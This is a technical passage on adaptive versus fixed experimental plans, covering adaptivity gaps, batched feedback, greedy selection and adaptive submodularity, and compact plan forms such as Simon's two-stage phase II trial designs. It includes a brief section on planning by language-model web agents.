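where $I$ ranges over all problems in the class. The two-assay example has a ratio of 2. The ratio for the cable with ten tests depends on the score. In bits, the adaptive plan gets 10 and the best fixed list about 3.46, a ratio of 2.9. If the score is instead the chance of naming the right segment, the adaptive plan gets 1 and the fixed list 11/1,024, a ratio of 93.

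In the stochastic knapsack problem, a fixed list does only a little worse than step-by-step planning. In the scheduling version, a planner has one hour on a machine and a set of jobs with known values and uncertain durations. The planner chooses the next job and learns its duration only by running it. A job that runs past the hour earns nothing and ends the session.

Dean and colleagues give an example with a one-hour limit and three jobs, each worth 1 point if finished in time. The first job takes 0.2 or 0.6 hours with equal probability, the second always takes 0.8, and the third takes 0.4 or 0.9 with equal probability. The best adaptive plan starts with the first job. If that takes 0.2 hours, the planner does the second job, which fits exactly. If it takes 0.6, the planner tries the third job, which fits half the time. This plan averages 1.75 points, while the best fixed order averages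 1.5, so the ratio of adaptive to fixed is 7/6.

Dean and colleagues prove that the ratio never exceeds 4, however many jobs there are. Their proof gives an efficient algorithm that finds a fixed order worth at least a quarter as much as the best adaptive plan. Their worst example has a ratio close to 5/4, and Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, found one with a ratio of 1 + 1/*e*, or about 1.37. The true worst case is therefore between 1.37 and 4. Barak and Talgam-Cohen also study a harsher version in which an overrun forfeits everything earned so far, and they place its worst-case ratio between 2 and 8.47.

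These bounds depend on the durations being independent. When a job finishes, the planner learns how much time is left but nothing about how long the other jobs will take. But on the cable, each answer changes the probabilities for all the remaining tests. The gap disappears if all durations follow exponential distributions. An older theorem that Dean and colleagues cite shows that the best plan is then a fixed order, from the highest value per expected hour to the lowest.

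The bounds also depend on the planner being unable to cancel a job. Suppose there are 100 jobs, each worth 1 point, and each is equally likely to finish instantly or to take longer than the hour. Without cancellation, even the best adaptive plan averages less than 1 point, because the first long job uses up the rest of the hour. A planner who could cancel every job that didn't finish instantly would average 50 points.

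### Testing components that may not work

A similar result applies to stochastic probing problems. Suppose a city has some old air-quality sensors, each of which works with a known probability, independently of the others. An engineer has time to test twenty of them and learns whether each one works before choosing the next. The score is the area that the working sensors among those tested can cover. This score is *submodular*, meaning that it has diminishing returns, because a sensor adds less area when others already cover part of its range. It is also monotone, since another working sensor never reduces the area.

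*(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing* (Bradac, Singla and Zuzic, 2019) proves that the gap for problems of this kind is exactly 2. This means that some fixed list of sensors always achieves at least half the value of the best adaptive plan, and no better guarantee is possible. The result holds under any limit on the sequence of tests, such as a budget or a travel route, as long as the engineer may always stop early. *Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Probing* (2016) had already shown that the gap was at most 3.

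Bradac and colleagues obtain the fixed list from the best adaptive plan. The engineer runs the adaptive plan on paper, drawing imaginary results from the known probabilities, and lists the sensors it would test. The real results will differ from the imaginary ones, so the list may include sensors that the adaptive plan would have skipped. To bound the loss, Bradac and colleagues define a stronger strategy that may count a sensor if it worked in either the imaginary run or the real one. This strategy does at least as well as the adaptive plan. Because returns diminish, two chances for each sensor are worth at most twice as much as one, so the fixed list keeps at least half the adaptive plan's value on average.

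The same recipe fails on the cable. If the technician imagines a fault at segment 700, the ten joints will cluster around segment 700, wherever the real fault is. Half the time, the first imagined answer is wrong, and the other nine tests all fall in the half of the cable without the fault. On average, such a list gives about 2 of the 10 bits. An imagined run is much less misleading for the sensors, because a wrong guess about one sensor makes the others worse choices only through overlaps in the area they cover.

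Even when the elements are independent, the gap can be arbitrarily large for general scores or constraints, as Bradac and colleagues point out. *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (2026) gives an example with *n* independent elements in which the planner may use only certain combinations of the elements tested, and the gap grows almost as fast as (log *n*)². Some scores that aren't submodular (they lack diminishing returns) still have a small gap. In a kidney exchange, for example, a planner tests whether possible exchanges are medically compatible and wants to arrange as many as possible without using anyone twice. A separate theorem by Bradac and colleagues limits the gap there to 4.

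### Reading results after each batch

A laboratory can compromise between a fixed list and a fully adaptive plan by running several experiments at a time and reading the results after each batch. *Sampling-Based Batch Sequential Design by Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) mentions industrial test chambers that hold hundreds of parts at once. Testing the parts one by one would give the most feedback, but it would leave most of the chamber empty and might take too long.

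In the cable example, a second round of feedback removes most of the loss. The technician tests 31 evenly spaced joints at once, which leaves a section of 32 segments, and then tests all 31 joints inside that section.

| Rounds of feedback | Tests in each round | Total tests to be sure of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 3 | 9, 9 and 10 | 28 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
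| 10 | 1 | 10 |

For *n* segments and *k* equal rounds, the total is $k(n^{1/k} - 1)$ tests. *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds* (2020) proves that no method can beat this order of growth, even if it picks its tests at random.

Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan (2021), in *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover*, prove a much more general theorem of the same form. Their planner buys items until a submodular score reaches a target *Q*, and wants to spend as little as possible. It knows the cost of each item beforehand but learns what the item contributes only after paying for it. In each of *r* rounds, the planner writes an order for all the remaining items and works down it until a stopping rule applies. It then uses everything it has seen to write the next order. If the items are independent, the expected cost is at most on the order of

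$$Q^{1/r} \log Q$$

times the cost of the best fully adaptive plan. For a target of 1,024, the factor $Q^{1/r}$ falls from 1,024 with one round to 32 with two and 4 with five. *Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity* (2018) shows that a factor close to $Q^{1/r}$ is unavoidable in the worst case.

With a single round, this loss is far larger than the factor of 2 for the sensors, although both problems have independent items and diminishing returns. The difference comes from the goal. The engineer with twenty tests wants to cover as much area as possible, so a list that misses a few streets still scores well. A planner who has to cover every street needs to know which ones are missing to buy the right sensor. Without that knowledge, the planner may have to try a long list of sensors that mostly cover the same streets.

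Ghuge and colleagues also treat items whose results are correlated. If there are *s* possible scenarios, such as the conditions a patient might have, the factor $s^{1/r}$ replaces $Q^{1/r}$, and the logarithms change slightly. The cable problem is of this type, with 1,024 scenarios. About log *s* rounds are enough to bring the cost within a logarithmic factor of the best adaptive plan's, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee much better, even with unlimited feedback.

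In the paper's experiments on covering problems with about 1,200 items, six or seven rounds did almost as well as full adaptivity. About six rounds were enough to identify the true scenario among roughly 400 in real data and 10,000 in synthetic data. The planner has to watch the results to know when to stop, so these rounds aren't quite batches. The paper also gives a version with true batches, which has a small chance of missing the target.

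In *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity*, Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni (2019) consider a planner who picks *k* of *n* items. The results may be correlated, but the expected benefit of an item never rises as results come in. On the order of log *n* × log *k* batches are enough to get about 63% of the value of the best fully sequential plan. If the number of batches grows more slowly than log *n*, no method can guarantee any constant fraction of that value.

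For the version of the knapsack problem where an overrun forfeits everything, Barak and Talgam-Cohen prove that checking the remaining capacity once can raise the expected value by up to a factor of 1.69. Dean and colleagues study a planner who must consider the items in a given order but can see how much room is left before deciding whether to insert or discard each one. Even with the worst possible order, the best such plan achieves at least 1/9.5 of the fully adaptive value.

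### Replanning the rest of the list

A laboratory can also run only the first step of the best fixed list, read the result, and then find the best fixed list for the remaining steps. If its probabilities are right, replanning this way never lowers its expected score, because the rest of the old list is always among the new candidates.

But the laboratory still chooses each step as if it would never read another result, so it can lose the benefit of feedback. In the two-assay example, the lists "run C, then A" and "run A, then B" tie for the best score. If the laboratory starts with C, it will switch to the reliable assay when it replans and get the full 1 bit. If it starts with A, replanning can't raise its expected score above 0.5. And if C cost even slightly more than an assay, the laboratory would never start with C, because the score of a fixed list doesn't include the benefit of using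 C's result to choose the next step.

The order of the list can cause the same trouble on the cable. Suppose the technician plans ten evenly spaced joints, tests the leftmost, and then spaces the remaining tests evenly over what is left. If the fault is near the right end, each test rules out only about 93 segments, and after ten tests about 93 candidates remain, as many as the original list would have left. Testing the middle joint first would rule out almost half the cable.

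Replanning is most useful when a surprise makes the remaining steps unworkable. *AEROS* (2026), which proposes a robot control architecture, compares a plan written once with a planner that runs again after every step. The experimenters made one part of the task, aligning a wrapper, fail 30% of the time. Across 100 trials, the static plan succeeded 70% of the time and replanning succeeded every time, but replanning took 4.4 steps on average, compared with 3.7 for the static plan. The static plan's success rate is about what one would expect if any misalignment ruins it, so the 30-point gain mostly reflects the failure rate the experimenters chose.

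### Language-model agents that plan first

Agents built on language models often write a plan in words before they act. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such agents do better if they keep revising the plan. It uses WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-contained websites, and keeps only the 158 tasks that an agent without a plan had failed in all 25 attempts, five with each of five models.

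In the static setup, a planner wrote one plan from the goal and a screenshot of the first page. A separate executor then chose up to 30 actions, each based on the plan and the current page. In the dynamic setup, a single agent wrote a new plan at every step. Zambrano and colleagues ran each task five times and report how many tasks an agent solved at least once and how reliably it solved those. Multiplying the two figures gives the overall success rates below, for setups that use one model throughout.

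| Model | New plan at every step | One plan, as a list of subgoals | One plan, in the best of four formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8% (narrative) |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 2.8% | 2.1% | 3.8% (checklist) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.5% (narrative) |

When the plans had the same format, revising them helped two of the models slightly and made no difference to the third. The advantage of 0.7 percentage points is only about five of the 790 runs. Static plans do better in the last column, but that column uses their best format, chosen after the results were known. The dynamic agents had only one format and also had to plan and act in the same call. All three models date from 2025, and stronger ones may behave differently.

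Zambrano and colleagues found that the dynamic agents often went in loops, lost track of their progress, or marked subtasks as complete too early. The argument that replanning never hurts depends on the planner replacing a plan only with one at least as good, but an agent that misjudges its progress can throw away a good plan. Replanning did help in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), where agents that revised their plans once, after exploring the website, completed significantly more subgoals. The revised plans resembled human plans less than the original plans did, but the agents could carry them out more often.

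The static agents in these tests fixed only their subgoals in advance. The executor still saw each new page before choosing its next click, so even these agents weren't strictly following a fixed list. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested how closely Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B keep to such plans on four benchmarks. When an agent had its plan only as text in the prompt and was free to choose each action, it carried out the declared steps in order in about a quarter of its runs on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. It almost never did so when the plan had eight to ten steps.

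Oota and colleagues then built separate programs that enforce different kinds of plan, including a fixed plan and one that the agent updates after each step. Compared with leaving the plan in the prompt, enforcement raised the success rate from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The best kind of plan varied with the task and sometimes with the model. On ALFWorld, the best method was to write several complete plans, carry out each one separately, and keep the run that a judge rated highest. A laboratory with a single week at the remote facility could not use this method, because it would have to run all its candidate protocols before choosing one.

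## What is lost when experiments are scored by their immediate result

A planner with a fixed list can look ahead but can't react to results. Greedy selection updates its probabilities and chooses again after every result, but it scores each experiment only by the information that experiment is expected to add immediately. In the two-assay example, it has the first result before it chooses the second run, yet it ends with 0.5 bits of information about θ, no better than the best fixed list.

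Greedy selection is nevertheless popular. Huan and colleagues explain that it is simple to set up, because a laboratory with software for designing one experiment can rerun that software after each result. It also suits a laboratory that doesn't know how many experiments it will be able to afford.

### The term that greedy selection drops

To compare greedy selection with full planning, we need a score that arrives in installments. Let $r(h_t, \xi, y)$ be the reward for running experiment $\xi$ after the history $h_t$ and seeing the result $y$. It could be the number of bits learned at that stage, minus the cost of the run. The full sequential objective is the average total over all $T$ stages:

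$$U(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h_T \mid \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(h_t, \xi_{t+1}, y_{t+1})\Big].$$

Working backwards, a planner who wants the highest total chooses

$$\xi_{t+1} \in \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{y} p(y \mid h_t, \xi)\,\big[\, r(h_t, \xi, y) + V_{t+1}(h_t, \xi, y) \,\big],$$

where $V_{t+1}$ now counts only the rewards still to come, assuming the best choices from then on. Greedy selection uses the same formula without the last term:

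$$\xi_{t+1}^{\text{greedy}} \in \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{y} p(y \mid h_t, \xi)\; r(h_t, \xi, y).$$

The missing term $V_{t+1}$ is the value of the planner's position after an experiment. No rewards follow the last stage, so the two formulas agree there. With two experiments, greedy selection can therefore go wrong only on the first. Seeing the result doesn't always repair the mistake, because the first experiment has already used up a run.

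Greedy selection also depends on how we divide the score among the stages. A laboratory could count its bits after each experiment or count them all at the end. Both methods lead to the same best plan, because the expected gains at each stage add up to the total. But if all the bits count at the end, every earlier experiment has an immediate reward of zero, so greedy selection cannot distinguish between them. *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models Using Policy Gradient* (Shen and Huan, 2021) therefore applies greedy selection only to the version that counts the gain at each stage.

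### Greedy selection in the two-assay example

A greedy selector compares how much information each first run would give about θ by itself. One run of A or B gives 0.19 bits and the calibration run C gives 0, so the selector picks an assay, say A.

After one run of A, running B or C would add 0.31 bits, and running A again would add 0.07. The selector therefore picks B or C and finishes with 0.5 bits, half of what the best plan gets.

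Now suppose the laboratory scores each run by the information it gives about θ and which assay is reliable, taken together. Each of these two unknowns has 1 bit of uncertainty.

| First run | Bits about θ | Bits about θ and the reliable assay together |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

On this score, one run of A is worth 0.5 bits. Its reading is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but it depends on θ only half the time and otherwise comes from A's coin flip. C is worth a full bit, so the selector picks C first. The reliable assay is then worth another bit, so the selector picks it next. This is the best plan, and the selector finds it without looking ahead.

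The loss from greedy selection therefore depends on both the score and the horizon. Knowing which assay is reliable is useful to this laboratory only because it makes the second run more informative. The joint score counts this knowledge, so it partly makes up for the missing term $V_{t+1}$.

But the joint score doesn't depend on how many runs are left, and crediting knowledge about equipment helps only if there is a later run in which to use it. With only one run, a selector using the joint score would still choose C and learn nothing about θ, while one using the original score would choose an assay and get 0.19 bits.

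Extra runs would also reduce the loss. With a third run, greedy selection on θ alone always yields the full bit. If the laboratory runs A and then C, it learns θ half the time and can otherwise run B. If it runs A and then B, it learns θ when they agree, and otherwise C shows which reading to believe. Greedy selection needs 2.5 runs on average, while the best plan needs two. When experiments are cheap, greedy selection may add only a little time.

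### Diminishing returns for adaptive plans

For some problems, we can show in advance that greedy selection will do fairly well. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) extends the idea of diminishing returns from sets of items to adaptive plans. Each experiment there has a fixed but unknown result, which the planner learns by running the experiment. After the history $h$, a greedy selector picks the experiment $\xi$ that maximizes $\Delta(\xi \mid h)$, the average amount that $\xi$ would add to the score.

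A score is *adaptive monotone* if $\Delta(\xi \mid h) \ge 0$ for every experiment and every history that can occur, so that another experiment never lowers the expected score. It is *adaptive submodular* if

$$\Delta(\xi \mid h) \ge \Delta(\xi \mid h')$$

whenever $h'$ contains everything in $h$ and possibly more, and $\xi$ is not yet in $h'$. In other words, no result can make an experiment that the planner hasn't run yet more valuable than it was before.

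The sensors in the previous section are an example. If each sensor works or fails independently, the engineer learns nothing about the others by finding out whether one works. A working sensor can only reduce the value its neighbors would add, and a broken one leaves that value unchanged.

Golovin and Krause prove that if a score has both properties, greedy selection with $k$ experiments gets at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the value of the best adaptive plan with $k$ experiments. More generally, if greedy selection runs for $\ell$ experiments,

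$$U(\pi^{\text{greedy}}_{[\ell]}) \;\ge\; \big(1 - e^{-\ell/k}\big)\, U(\pi^{*}_{[k]}),$$

where the brackets give the number of experiments. With twice as many experiments as the best plan, for example, greedy selection gets at least 86% of that plan's value.

This is because each greedy step closes part of the gap to the best plan. If the planner carried out the whole best plan after the experiments it has already run, its expected score would, by monotonicity, be at least as high as that of the best plan alone. The best plan has $k$ experiments, and because returns diminish, none of them can be expected to add more than the most valuable experiment available now. So running that experiment closes at least $1/k$ of the gap on average. After $k$ greedy steps, the gap is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of its original size, which is a quarter when $k = 2$ and less than $1/e$ for every $k$.

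If the planner always picks an experiment worth at least half as much as the most valuable one, it still has a guarantee, but the guarantee falls from 63% to 39%. Under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% for all problems of this kind. As with fixed lists, the guarantee is weaker when the planner has to reach a target at the lowest cost. Greedy selection may then cost more than the best plan by a factor that grows with the square of a logarithm.

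Diminishing returns also save computation. Since an experiment's value can never rise, its value from an earlier stage is an upper limit on its value now. The selector can skip any experiment whose old value is below the best updated value. In two sensor problems, this made Golovin and Krause's program about 4 to 40 times faster.

The choice of score also matters for the cable with 1,024 segments. A greedy selector that scores tests by bits of information makes the same ten halving tests as the best plan, even though this score isn't adaptive submodular. Testing the joint after segment 256 is worth 0.81 bits at the start, but 1 bit once the technician knows that the fault is in the left half, because the joint then divides the remaining candidates evenly.

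We can instead score a test by the share of the original probability it rules out. Testing the same joint rules out 0.375 on average at the start and 0.25 later, so its value falls. Golovin and Krause prove that this score is adaptive submodular for problems in diagnosis and machine learning where each test eliminates some hypotheses. Both scores are highest for the joint that divides the candidates most evenly, so greedy selection chooses the same tests with either one. But the guarantee applies to the probability ruled out, not to the number of bits.

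### Preparation that pays off only later

In the two-assay example, a run of C gives 0 bits of information about θ at the start and 0.31 bits after a run of A. Because the value of C rises, the score isn't adaptive submodular, and the guarantee that greedy selection gets at least 75% of the best value with two runs doesn't apply. Greedy selection gets only 50% here.

The joint score isn't adaptive submodular either. A run of A is worth 0.5 bits at first, but 1 bit if C shows that A is reliable. If C favors B instead, a run of A is worth nothing, so its average value stays at 0.5 bits. But the condition has to hold after every result, not just on average. Greedy selection still finds the best plan with this score, so the condition is sufficient for good performance but not necessary.

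Whether the condition holds can depend on the probabilities alone. Suppose the engineer's sensors all come from one factory batch, and it is equally likely that all of them work or that none do. Finding one that works then doubles the expected value of a sensor in an uncovered part of the city, so the condition fails. If the sensors failed independently, the condition would hold for the same sensors and the same map.

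Golovin and Krause mention "treasure hunting" problems as an extreme case, in which the states of many items together encode the location of a treasure. In a simple version, a prize is in one of 1,024 numbered boxes, and ten face-down cards each show one binary digit of that box's number. A player has eleven moves, each of which turns over a card or opens a box, and scores 1 point for finding the prize.

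The best plan is to turn over all ten cards and then open the right box. A greedy player never turns over a card, because a card can't contain the prize, while a random box has a 1 in 1,024 chance of containing it. After eleven boxes, the greedy player has found the prize with probability 11/1,024, or about 1%. With more boxes and cards, the ratio between the two plans' chances of success grows without limit.

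The player can avoid this by planning three moves ahead, making the first move and then planning again. Turning over two cards and opening a box finds the prize with probability 4/1,024, while opening three boxes finds it with probability 3/1,024. The player therefore starts with a card, and the same comparison favors another card until the player has enough moves left to be sure of the prize. Planning three moves ahead works as well here as planning all eleven because every card helps a little by itself.

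If the cards were instead parts of a coded message that made no sense until the player had all ten, looking ten moves ahead from the start would be no better than looking one move ahead, because ten moves are too few to both complete the message and open the box. How far ahead a selector needs to look depends on how long preparation can go on before it brings any benefit.

An experiment can also prepare for the next one by changing the physical situation. Golovin and Krause note that their condition doesn't directly cover this, because it assumes that an experiment reveals a state without altering it. A common example is a vehicle carrying a sensor, because where it takes one measurement affects where it can go next.

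### Finding the source of a plume

Huan and Marzouk test the methods on a simulated chemical leak. A vehicle on a line measures the concentration of the chemical to locate its source. The source is probably near position 0, with a standard deviation of 2. The vehicle starts at 5.5 and can move up to 3 units before each measurement. The score is the information gained about the source, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), minus a fixed penalty for each measurement and a penalty that rises with the square of the distance moved.

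In one test, the vehicle makes two measurements. The air is calm until the first, and then a wind carries the plume 10 units to the right before the second. The greedy vehicle usually starts by moving left toward the plume, and then has to turn around and follow it. The vehicle that plans for both measurements usually moves right immediately to be closer when the plume arrives. Over 1,000 simulated runs, greedy selection averages a score of 0.07 and full sequential planning averages 0.15.

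Full planning has the higher average, 0.35 against 0.27, before a fixed deduction of 0.1 per measurement. The deduction is the same for every plan, and subtracting it makes this more modest difference appear twofold. Each average has a standard error of 0.02, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

A second test compares full planning with a fixed list. The vehicle now also has a precise sensor, which it may use only if the first measurement has reduced its uncertainty enough. The fixed list sends the vehicle right to wait for the plume. The full plan sends it left, where the first reading is likely to be more informative. The vehicle qualifies to use the precise sensor in about 55% of runs under the full plan, compared with 8% under the fixed list. The full plan scores 0.26 and the fixed list 0.15.

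Moving left was the greedy mistake in the first test, but it is the right choice here because early information makes a better instrument available. Looking ahead can favor taking an immediate gain as well as giving one up.

Shen and Huan use a similar problem in two dimensions, with a source somewhere in a square and a vehicle that starts at the center. They represent each plan with a neural network and average its score over 10,000 simulated runs.

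In Shen and Huan's first test, the source is still off when the vehicle makes the first of its two measurements. The most informative places for the second measurement are the corners of the square, but the vehicle can't reach a corner from the center in one move. Greedy selection keeps the vehicle where it is, because moving is penalized and there is nothing to measure yet. The full plan sends it toward a corner early despite the penalty, and scores 0.615 to greedy selection's 0.552. Shen and Huan don't score a fixed list in this test, but the best one would match the best adaptive plan, because the first reading contains only noise and there is nothing to react to.

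In the other two tests, a wind blows toward the top right corner and grows stronger with time. One has two measurements and no penalty for moving. The other has four measurements, a penalty for moving, and a source whose strength and width are also unknown.

| Test | Measurements | Fixed list | Greedy selection | Full sequential plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and Marzouk, wind starts after the first measurement | 2 | not scored | 0.07 | 0.15 |
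| Huan and Marzouk, precise sensor | 2 | 0.15 | not scored | 0.26 |
| Shen and Huan, source off at first | 2 | not scored | 0.552 | 0.615 |
| Shen and Huan, growing wind | 2 | 1.264 | 1.178 | 1.344 |
| Shen and Huan, growing wind, more unknowns | 4 | 2.856 | 3.057 | 3.435 |

With two measurements in a growing wind, the fixed list beats greedy selection. The greedy vehicle goes to the best place for its first measurement, toward the bottom left, and is then badly placed for the second, when the top right has become more informative. The fixed list accounts for the wind from the start. It loses only a little by ignoring the first reading, because that reading could improve only one later choice.

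With four measurements, the order reverses and greedy selection does better than the fixed list. The fixed list still makes the better first move, since its first reading tends to leave a half circle of possible source locations, while the greedy vehicle's leaves a full circle. But three later choices could now respond to earlier readings, and the fixed list can't adapt any of them. Shen and Huan find that this disadvantage outweighs the better first move.

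In Shen and Huan's tests, the full plan scores 11% to 14% more than greedy selection, much less than the hundredfold difference in the treasure hunt. One reason is that a greedy vehicle still collects a lot of information. It reacts to every reading, and its last measurement is the best one available from where it ends up. Poor early moves lose it some distance or some detail about the source, but its later readings are still useful. The percentages compare the plans that the computer found, which may not be the best of each kind.

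In another of Huan and Marzouk's tests, the score determines whether looking ahead matters a great deal or hardly at all. The laboratory measures an unknown number twice, choosing a signal strength from 0.1 to 3 each time. As with the scales in the previous section, the readings don't affect which settings are best, so fixing both settings in advance loses nothing. If the score counts only information, greedy selection loses nothing either, because the strongest signal is always the most informative.

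Huan and Marzouk make the problem harder by adding a penalty at the end if the variance is far from 2. The best plan then scores about 0.78. A greedy selector that counts only information would still use the strongest signal twice, reduce the variance to about 0.06 and score about −23. If it applied the penalty after each measurement, it would come within 0.001 of the best score while still looking only one measurement ahead.

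## Writing a multi-stage procedure compactly: decision trees, controllers and programs

A laboratory that selects greedily never has to write a plan down, because it works out each step when the step is due. If it chooses a complete adaptive plan instead, it has to write that plan in a form that staff can follow. If the forty-stage protocol for the remote facility listed the next assay for every possible history, and each assay had two possible results, the protocol would need 2⁴⁰ − 1 entries, or about 1.1 trillion. With ten assays to choose from, the list would take about 457 gigabytes.

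No notation can make all of these plans short. There are only 2¹⁰⁰ different texts of 100 bits, so they can describe at most that many plans, a tiny fraction of the total. If the protocol has to be short, the notation therefore determines which plans the selector can consider. For example, the staff's lookup table gives the next assay for each combination of assay and result. Its 20 entries cover all forty stages because the staff reuse them, but the table can't express a plan in which the next assay depends on anything before the latest result.

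### Four ways to write a plan

| Form | What it stores | How the staff find the next step | What it can't express at a given size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | An experiment for every history the plan can reach | Follow the branch for the latest result | Plans with more decision points than the tree has nodes |
| Finite-state controller | A set of numbered states, each with an experiment and a next state for each result | Move to the state listed for the latest result | Plans that must tell apart more situations than there are states |
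| Parameterized policy | The numbers in a fixed formula | Put the history, or a summary of it, into the formula | Plans outside the formula's family, whatever the numbers |
| Program | A text of instructions | Run the text on the history | Plans with no pattern that fits into the text |

A decision tree is wasteful when different histories call for the same continuation, because each history needs its own copy of it. Suppose a plan repeats a test until it has come out positive three times, with a limit of forty runs. A tree for this plan has 10,700 nodes. A controller needs only 117 states, plus one for stopping, because it merges all histories with the same number of runs and positives. Without the limit, the tree would be infinite, but the controller would need only three states plus the stopping state.

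In the two-assay example, the winning plan runs C and then the reliable assay. A controller needs three states to do this, one for each experiment. With only two states, it can score at most 0.5 bits, and this size limit lowers the score by as much as the missing note between shifts did. If its states are for C and A, for instance, and C shows that B is reliable, the controller cannot run B.

A limit on memory can also change what players do in a game. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), cite a theorem by Neyman about the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. If players with unlimited memory know the number of rounds, their only equilibrium is to defect throughout. But if the players are finite-state controllers whose number of states is less than exponential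 in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

A program can be much shorter than a tree or a controller, as the cable with 1,024 segments shows. The halving plan is a tree with 1,023 nodes, and a controller needs as many states because every history calls for a test at a different joint. A controller with 100 states could test at most 100 joints, which would divide the cable into 101 sections, too few to identify every segment. The program needs only one line, "test the middle joint of the section that still contains the fault." The technician only has to remember where that section begins and ends.

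Trees, controllers and formulas can all be written as programs, so a program can express any plan that they can. But a plan that assigns an arbitrary joint to every history needs a program about as long as the full table. A short program may also take too long to run if the next experiment has to start soon.

### A clinical trial in four numbers

A phase II cancer trial tests whether a new drug is active enough to justify further development. Doctors usually measure the share of patients who respond, meaning that their tumors shrink by at least half. In *Optimal Two-Stage Designs for Phase II Clinical Trials* (1989), Simon considers trials in which doctors treat one group of patients, count the responses, and then either stop or treat a second group. He allows only two stages because a response can take weeks or months to assess, and the trial may have to pause enrollment in the meantime.

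Four numbers define each candidate plan. The doctors treat $n_1$ patients, and if $r_1$ or fewer respond, they stop and reject the drug. Otherwise they continue until they have treated $n$ patients in total, and they reject the drug if $r$ or fewer have responded.

The investigator first states a response rate $p_0$ that would be too low to be interesting and a rate $p_1$ that would be worth pursuing. The investigator also sets a limit α on the probability of accepting a drug with rate $p_0$, and a limit β on the probability of rejecting one with rate $p_1$. Among the designs that respect both limits, Simon looks for the one that treats the fewest patients on average if the drug is poor. This average is

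$$EN = n_1 + (1 - PET)(n - n_1),$$

where $PET$, the probability of early termination, is the binomial probability that $r_1$ or fewer of the first $n_1$ patients respond when the rate is $p_0$.

Simon's computer program finds the design by enumerating the possible totals $n$, every first-stage size $n_1$ below $n$, and every limit $r_1$ from 0 to $n_1$. For each combination, it finds the largest $r$ that keeps the risk of rejecting a good drug within β. A larger $r$ makes it harder for any drug to pass, so the largest allowed $r$ gives the most protection against accepting a poor one. If the risk of accepting a poor drug is also within α, the program compares the design's average size with the smallest found so far.

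The program can't stop the first time a larger $n$ gives a worse result, because patients come in whole numbers and the best average rises and falls as $n$ grows. Simon therefore continued until the optimum was clear. The search is small by modern standards, with 11,440 combinations of $n$, $n_1$ and $r_1$ for all totals up to 40 patients.

The first row of Simon's table is for $p_0 = 0.05$, $p_1 = 0.25$ and limits of 0.10 on both errors. The best design treats nine patients and stops if none respond. Otherwise it continues to 24 patients and rejects the drug if two or fewer respond. If the true response rate is 5%, the trial stops early with probability 0.95⁹, or 0.63, and treats 14.5 patients on average. The trial accepts a drug with a 5% response rate with probability 0.093 and rejects one with a 25% response rate with probability 0.097, both just within the limits. A trial with a single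 group would need 20 patients to meet the same limits.

This adaptive plan is chosen in full before the first patient enrolls, and its score covers both stages. The trial can produce about 16.7 million different histories if we record every patient's response in order, but the plan fits into four numbers because it uses only the count of responses.

The choice still depends on the score. Simon also lists "minimax" designs, which have the smallest possible maximum sample size. To distinguish a 10% response rate from 30% with both error rates at 0.10, the design with the lowest average sample size treats 19.8 patients on average if the drug is poor and 35 at most. The minimax design treats 20.4 on average and 25 at most. Simon notes that if a hospital enrolls only ten patients a year, the design with the lower average could take a year longer.

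*Modified Simon's minimax and optimal two-stage designs* points out that minimizing the average sample size favors a small first stage with a high chance of stopping, which can end trials of good drugs too early. In the first row of Simon's table, a drug with a 25% response rate fails in the first stage with probability 0.075, which is about three quarters of the total risk of rejecting it.

Simon's four numbers also can't describe a plan in which the size of the second group depends on how many patients responded in the first, such as one that enrolls more patients after a borderline result than after a clear one. *Adaptive two-stage designs in phase II clinical trials* (2006) adds this option. *Minimax and admissible adaptive two-stage designs in phase II clinical trials* (Shan, Zhang and Jiang, 2016) searches for such designs with branch and bound, which can discard whole groups of candidates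 without scoring each one.

Even so, Shan and colleagues describe Simon's design as the most widely used multi-stage design in phase II trials. It is also easy to obtain, because Zhang and Yuan, in *Simon's Two-Stage Design*, provide software that takes the two response rates and the error limits and returns a design and a template for the trial protocol.

### A neural network trained before the first experiment

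Simon's plan uses almost nothing from the history except one count. When the best next experiment depends on the history in a more complicated way, a neural network can serve as the formula. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* trains such a network to choose experiments that show which of many factors affect an outcome, for example which ingredients of a culture medium help cells grow. Each experiment sets every factor to a high or low level. With 12 factors, there are 4,096 possible experiments, and the response can be any number, so a full decision tree would need infinitely many branches.

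The network's weights don't change once the experiments begin, and the laboratory's computer does no search during them. To choose the next experiment, the computer turns the history into a fixed-length summary and passes it through the network. The network returns one number for each factor, and the sign of that number determines whether the factor is set high or low.

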